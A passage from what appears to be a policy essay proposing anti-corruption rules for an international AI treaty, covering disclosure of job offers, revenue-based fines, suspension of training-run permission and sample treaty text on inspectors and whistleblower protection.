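If an official approaches a developer about a job, the developer should have to tell the ethics office within three days, and the official should have to do the same if a developer approaches her. If only one side reports a conversation, the ethics office knows that the other is hiding it.

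Fines on developers have to reflect what they could gain from a friendly official. Suppose a $5 million job offer would save a developer from surrendering $310 million of chips. A fine of three times the offer would be only $15 million. If the developer had a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1.2 billion to make the offer unprofitable on average. A fixed sum of that size would bankrupt a start-up, so states should set fines as a percentage of worldwide revenue. The council should also be able to suspend a developer's permission to start large training runs. Suspension would work on state laboratories too, whereas fining a ministry only moves money from one part of a government to another.

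Some governments will be reluctant to punish their own leading developer. The council should be able to treat a state's failure to investigate as a breach of the treaty, but a rival's accusation alone would not be enough evidence.

For example, the treaty could say, "An inspector appointed by the Conference for a single term shall investigate the Director-General. Judges from outside the Agency shall hear any official before the Agency imposes a sanction. If an official with a forbidden or undeclared tie prepared a decision or cast a vote that could have changed the result, the Council shall vote on it again, and temporary safeguards shall remain in force until it does. Each Party shall penalise any developer that offers an official a job, shares or another benefit. Neither a Party nor the Agency shall punish anyone for reporting a breach in good faith."
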